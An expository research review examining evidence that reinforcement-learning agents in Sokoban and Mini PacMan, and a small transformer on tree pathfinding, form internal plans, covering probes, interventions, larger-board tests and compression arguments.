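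Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. They divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 items, of which the teams rediscovered an average of 8.33 without web access. The teams did not find that routes grow from both boxes and targets. The result mildly supports the original analysis, since the teams chose their own probes. The underlying language models may have been trained on the 2025 paper, although other research systems built on the same models recovered at most about a fifth of the items. Because the experiment tests how well AI systems do research, measured against the earlier findings, it provides no evidence on whether other networks plan and adds no row to this table.

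### One layer or nine

DRC(1,9), DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) all make nine layer passes before each action. DRC(1,9) runs one set of weights nine times, while DRC(9,1) runs nine different sets once each. They also differ in memory. Each layer keeps a hidden state and a cell state, both with 32 numbers per square, so DRC(1,9) has 64 numbers per square and DRC(9,1) has 576.

After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9 per cent of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2 per cent. With five thinking steps, DRC(1,9) solved an additional 0.8 per cent of medium levels and DRC(9,1) an additional 5.3 per cent. If Bush and colleagues used 1,000 medium levels, as they did for their main agent, 0.8 per cent is eight levels, which is too few to be good evidence of planning. Better evidence comes from inside DRC(1,9), where a map of future moves became more accurate during the thinking steps and edits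 to that map redirected the agent. DRC(1,9) seems to form plans, but refining them for longer rarely turns a failure into a success.

DRC(1,1) makes only one layer pass per step. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for its box directions, which had an F1 score of 72.3 on medium levels and predicted near pushes better than distant ones. The plan improves during thinking steps, which also remove more than 60 per cent of the agent's early cycles, compared with about 75 per cent for DRC(3,3). Thinking steps raise its success rate on medium levels much as they do for DRC(3,3). However, levels that need more thinking steps have longer solutions for DRC(3,3) but not for DRC(1,1).

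If DRC(1,1) lacked only layer passes, waiting long enough should have let it solve levels with longer solutions too. It may also have too little memory, since DRC(3,3) uses 59 of its 96 hidden-state channels for paths and a single-layer network has only 32 channels in total. Researchers could test this by widening the single layer. Taufeeque and colleagues also found DRC(1,1)'s training unstable and could not reproduce the learning curve that Guez and colleagues published for it, so their copy may be weaker than the architecture allows.

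In DRC(9,1), probes find the box routes in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the box routes work much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe is slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network finalizes the routes in layer 6 and that later layers mostly compute how the agent should carry them out.

DRC(9,1) also takes more environment steps to reach a plan than the other two networks, despite making the same number of layer passes per step, possibly because only some of its layers extend routes. If three of its nine layers do, each route gets three extensions per step, whereas the single layer of DRC(1,9) could extend it nine times. Running the same weights repeatedly may make planning faster, even if it leaves the network with less memory.

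### Plans in networks without memory

A ResNet keeps no memory between steps, so it has to build its whole plan in one forward pass. In the 24-block ResNet, the probe for box pushes gets more accurate up to about the tenth layer and the probe for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, after which each gets worse. Box routes come before the agent's path, as they do in the DRCs. Bush and colleagues show the maps for four levels. In two of them the network has a successful plan by the tenth layer, and in the other two it fails to find one.

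The interventions are harder to interpret. Edits in the ResNet's first layer were very successful, although probes decoded the plan better from later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan in the first layer and then refines it. But the first layer is also closest to the image of the board, and, as in the DRC, the vector for "never" may partly encode walls. These edits therefore do not show that the first layer contains a plan.

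Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on all layers of their nine-block ResNet together and reached an F1 score of 84.5. Probes trained on single layers improved over the first four layers, and the best reached 63.9. The plan did not become more accurate as the game went on, as one would expect from a network that keeps no memory between steps. They describe this plan as causally represented, but for this network they report only probe scores, not the edits that their definition requires.

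The two ResNets suggest that a network without memory can form a plan but cannot improve it from one step to the next. They also suggest that planning does not require applying the same weights repeatedly. Each ResNet block has its own weights, so if the network extends a route block by block, training must have produced a version of the rule for extending routes in several blocks.

A supervised experiment gives a cleaner example of this. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in binary trees. The input lists the connections in a tree and names a goal, and the network must output the path from the root. They found that the network works backward from the goal, moving up the tree from layer to layer. It also works on other sections of the path in parallel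 and stores the results at particular positions in its input. The number of layers limits how far it can go.

Growing a route backward from a goal therefore does not depend on reward, recurrence or a grid. However, the transformer learned from correct paths, while the Sokoban agent had to discover them. The transformer's task is also simpler because every node in a tree has at most one parent. The path back from the goal never branches, so the network does not have to choose between rival routes or abandon one.

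### A second game

In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food and avoids ghosts in a maze. Eating a power pill lets it eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on randomly generated 13-by-13 mazes. They first probed for the label that had worked in Sokoban, the direction in which the agent will next enter each square, and found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they found probes that could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps.

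A one-square probe could predict whether the agent would visit a square, but a probe needed a three-by-three patch to also predict the agent's direction. The network may store only the visits, or it may spread each direction over neighbouring squares. In the published examples, the predicted squares tend to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or an edible ghost. Large parts of the path change during the game, and sometimes several paths appear at once.

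This is the weakest evidence in the table. Bush and colleagues call it very preliminary and report no interventions. Their baseline is also easy to beat. One square of the raw maze does not show where the agent is, and the agent can only visit squares within 16 steps. A network that stored each square's distance from the agent would give a probe much better information than the raw maze, even if the network represented no plan. A better baseline would include that distance.

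The language-model results in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) show that a network may not use the future content that a probe can read from it. The results for Mini PacMan, DRC(1,1) and the nine-block ResNet do not yet rule this out.

Mini PacMan may also need less planning than Sokoban. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) varied how MuZero planned in a range of tasks, including both games. They found that planning helped mainly during learning, and shallow search did as well as more elaborate methods except on the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation. These results come from a network with an explicit search, but they show that a high score is poor evidence of deep planning, even in a game that people regard as a planning task.

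A short planning horizon would also make sense in Mini PacMan because ghosts can disrupt a long route, whereas nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it. The different results could therefore reflect the game rather than a failure to plan. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Changing the level

A reusable planner should produce sensible routes in situations that training never included. Bush and colleagues tested this on their main DRC(3,3) network by changing levels in four ways. They drew its planned box routes for five hand-built examples of each change.

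Bush and colleagues first removed the agent from the board. No move can affect such a level, and none like it appeared in training, but the network still formed routes connecting boxes to targets. This suggests that it can form box routes without a starting position for the agent. In some levels, the routes later faded until the map was empty, which the researchers could not explain.

In levels with five or six boxes instead of four, the network again connected boxes to targets. Guez and colleagues had already shown that a DRC can solve levels with extra boxes, and these maps suggest how. If the same local rules start a route at every box and target, extra boxes and targets lead to more routes.

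Other levels changed while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route after the first step, the network formed a different route in all five examples. This is evidence that the network plans from the current board rather than following a route stored at the start. It also shows that the network can repair a plan after a change that cannot happen in ordinary Sokoban.

Removing a wall to open a shorter route had less consistent effects. The network switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives.

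The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues later found in their own DRC(3,3) would explain the difference between adding and removing a wall. A new wall puts a negative activation on the planned route, which spreads and weakens it. Removing a wall doesn't weaken the old route, which is already strong enough to suppress a new one. The network would therefore change its plan more reliably when the plan becomes impossible than when it only becomes inefficient. Ten examples are too few to confirm this, but researchers could test it on thousands of ordinary levels by adding or removing walls at different times.

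### Larger boards

The recurrent layers of a DRC can process a grid of any size, but its output layers only work on the ten-by-ten training grid, outer walls included, because they have separate weights for each square. To test the network on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers in their 2024 study. Their replacement uses a probe on the last recurrent layer to score the four possible moves at each square, then combines the scores across the board with a small formula. It has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the original layers.

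The replacement output was fitted on 3,000 levels of the usual size, with the recurrent layers left unchanged. On medium levels, it chose the same move as the original output 77.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would choose a different move about seven times in a 30-move solution. The agent can still finish many levels, so either most of these differences are harmless or the recurrent layers can replan from the new position.

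With this replacement, the network solved a 13-by-17 level with more than four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried it on a large collection of levels made by people:

| Size of level | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten by ten | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than ten squares in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than ten squares in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The decline reflects difficulty as well as size, because many of the large levels are also very hard. In an easier set called "Sokoban Jr. 1", the network solved 14 of the 19 levels that exceed ten squares in both dimensions (74 per cent) and 37 of the other 41 (90 per cent). It solved none of the 50 levels in a set called "Sokoban", nearly all of which are large. Some failures may also come from the replacement output, which loses information that the original layers used.

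Thinking steps usually helped a little. On most sets of levels, two to four steps were useful and more brought no further gain, but one large level needed 128.

Taufeeque and colleagues separated length from difficulty by building levels where the agent must push boxes through a long zigzag. The solution is simple, but the route gets longer as the board grows. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onward. More thinking steps did not help, so lack of time cannot explain the limit.

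The later analysis of the weights suggests that long routes fade before they connect. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2 in 2025, the same network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, which has 16 times the area of a training level.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small change could matter. If each copy of an arrow kept 80 per cent of the previous arrow's activation, only 11 per cent would remain after ten squares. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each square to 96 per cent, leaving 66 per cent after ten squares. The real network has gates and receives activation from both ends of a route, so these numbers are only illustrative.

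The tests differ in how much help the network received:

| Test | Result | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Five or six boxes | Routes connect boxes and targets | None |
| Agent absent | Routes form, but sometimes fade later | None |
| Wall added during play | New route in five of five examples | None |
| Wall removed during play | Shorter route in three of five examples | None |
| Level of 13 by 17 | Solved | Output layers replaced |
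| Zigzags up to 15 by 15 | Solved | Output layers replaced |
| Zigzags up to 25 by 25 | Solved | Output layers replaced, kernels multiplied by 1.2 |
| Level of 40 by 40 | Solved | Output layers replaced, kernels multiplied by 1.4 |

The 40-by-40 result is evidence about the mechanism more than about the trained agent's abilities. The researchers used their knowledge of the kernels to choose a factor that made long routes stable. Their success supports their account of the kernels, but the agent could not have made this adjustment itself. The result also comes from a single level, so it does not show how often the method works on boards of that size.

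### Squares, levels, goals and tasks

These tests involve several kinds of reuse, some of which the architecture provides without further training. Once the network has learned a rule that extends a route by one square, convolution applies it everywhere on the board and recurrence repeats it at every tick. A larger board therefore mostly tests whether this repetition stays stable.

Reuse across levels owes more to training. Convolution applies the same rule at every position, whether the rule is good or bad, and the design doesn't specify that routes should start at boxes, avoid walls and end at targets. The network's high success rate on unseen levels, and its ability to repair routes after a wall appears, show that the same learned machinery works on many different boards, which is good evidence for a reusable planner within Sokoban.

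Whether the planner can be reused for new goals depends on what counts as a new goal. Every level puts the targets in different places, so the network finds routes to new destinations. But its aim is always to put boxes on targets, and its input has no place for another instruction, such as leaving one box where it is. The tests with extra boxes and targets change the number of destinations but not this aim.

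These experiments did not test whether a planner learned on one task can be reused on another. The Mini PacMan agent has the same architecture as the Sokoban agent, but Bush and colleagues trained it separately, so it shows at most that a DRC can learn something similar in both games. Testing reuse would require transferring the trained recurrent layers to a new game and measuring whether the agent learned faster than one that started from random weights.

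The way the Sokoban network stores the game's rules would probably limit how well its planner transfers to other games. MuZero keeps its learned model separate from its search procedure, so the same search can work with a model of another game. In the Sokoban network, the kernels that extend a route also encode how a push moves a box. If boxes in a new game slid until they hit a wall, those kernels would have to change. The planner works on many Sokoban boards partly because they all have the same rules.

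### What the weights suggest about compression

According to the compression argument, a varied task favours one compact procedure over many stored answers. A rough calculation supports this if the stored answers are a plain list of routes. The training set has 900,000 levels with a median solution of 30 moves, so storing one solution per level at two bits per move would take roughly 54 million bits. The DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters, which would hold only about 41 million bits even if each could hold 32 useful bits. The network therefore had to find some regularity in the levels, although learning good heuristics would also have met that requirement.

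Penalties on large weights seem to have played little part in shaping the planner. Both groups penalized the weights of the output heads, but neither describes a penalty on the recurrent weights, where the planning takes place. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their penalty had essentially no effect. Any pressure towards a compact planner must therefore have come mostly from the task, the architecture or the training algorithm.

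The trained network as a whole is not especially compact either. The first output layer connects 3,200 numbers, 32 for each of the 100 squares, to 256 units. This takes 819,200 weights, or 64 per cent of the network's parameters, and each weight applies to only one square. Yet the 135-parameter replacement reproduces more than three quarters of the moves. Training did not favour removing this redundancy, because unused or repetitive weights do not reduce the reward.

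Sokoban's rules stay the same when the board is rotated, so a very compact program could describe how to extend a route in one direction and rotate that procedure for the other three. The DRC instead has separate channels for each direction. Box movement has 3 channels for up, 6 for down, 5 for left and 6 for right, and agent movement has 3, 2, 1 and 4 respectively.

Ordinary convolution shares weights between squares but not between directions. The kernel that copies an arrow to the right cannot also copy one upward, so the network had to learn a separate set of rules for each of the four directions. The sets differ in size, which suggests that training found four similar procedures with different details rather than exact copies of one procedure. One visible effect is the bias towards "down" when two routes are equally good.

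The number of channels is still a poor measure of description length. Some channels hold near moves and others distant ones, and a direction with fewer channels may rely more on the 29 channels that combine several directions. A simple behavioural test would be to rotate thousands of levels and compare how well the agent solves them in each orientation. If it did worse when the solution required many upward pushes, having fewer channels for "up" would probably be a real weakness.

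The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the compression argument, in which the planner is far shorter than a list of solutions but much longer than the shortest possible program. It does not show that compression caused the planner to develop. DRC(1,9) reuses its weights more than the other nine-pass networks, and it solved fewer levels than DRC(9,1) after the same amount of training. But it also has much less memory, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of a shorter description from that of less room for plans.

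Bush and colleagues leave the role of architecture and environment to future work, and none of the comparisons in the table isolates capacity, regularisation or the number of goals. To isolate capacity, researchers could give DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) the same total memory and train them equally long. They could then separately vary the penalty on the recurrent weights and the number of goals an agent must pursue on the same boards. They would measure how reliably an edit to a future move changes the present one, since success rates and probe scores can rise without any change in how much the network plans.
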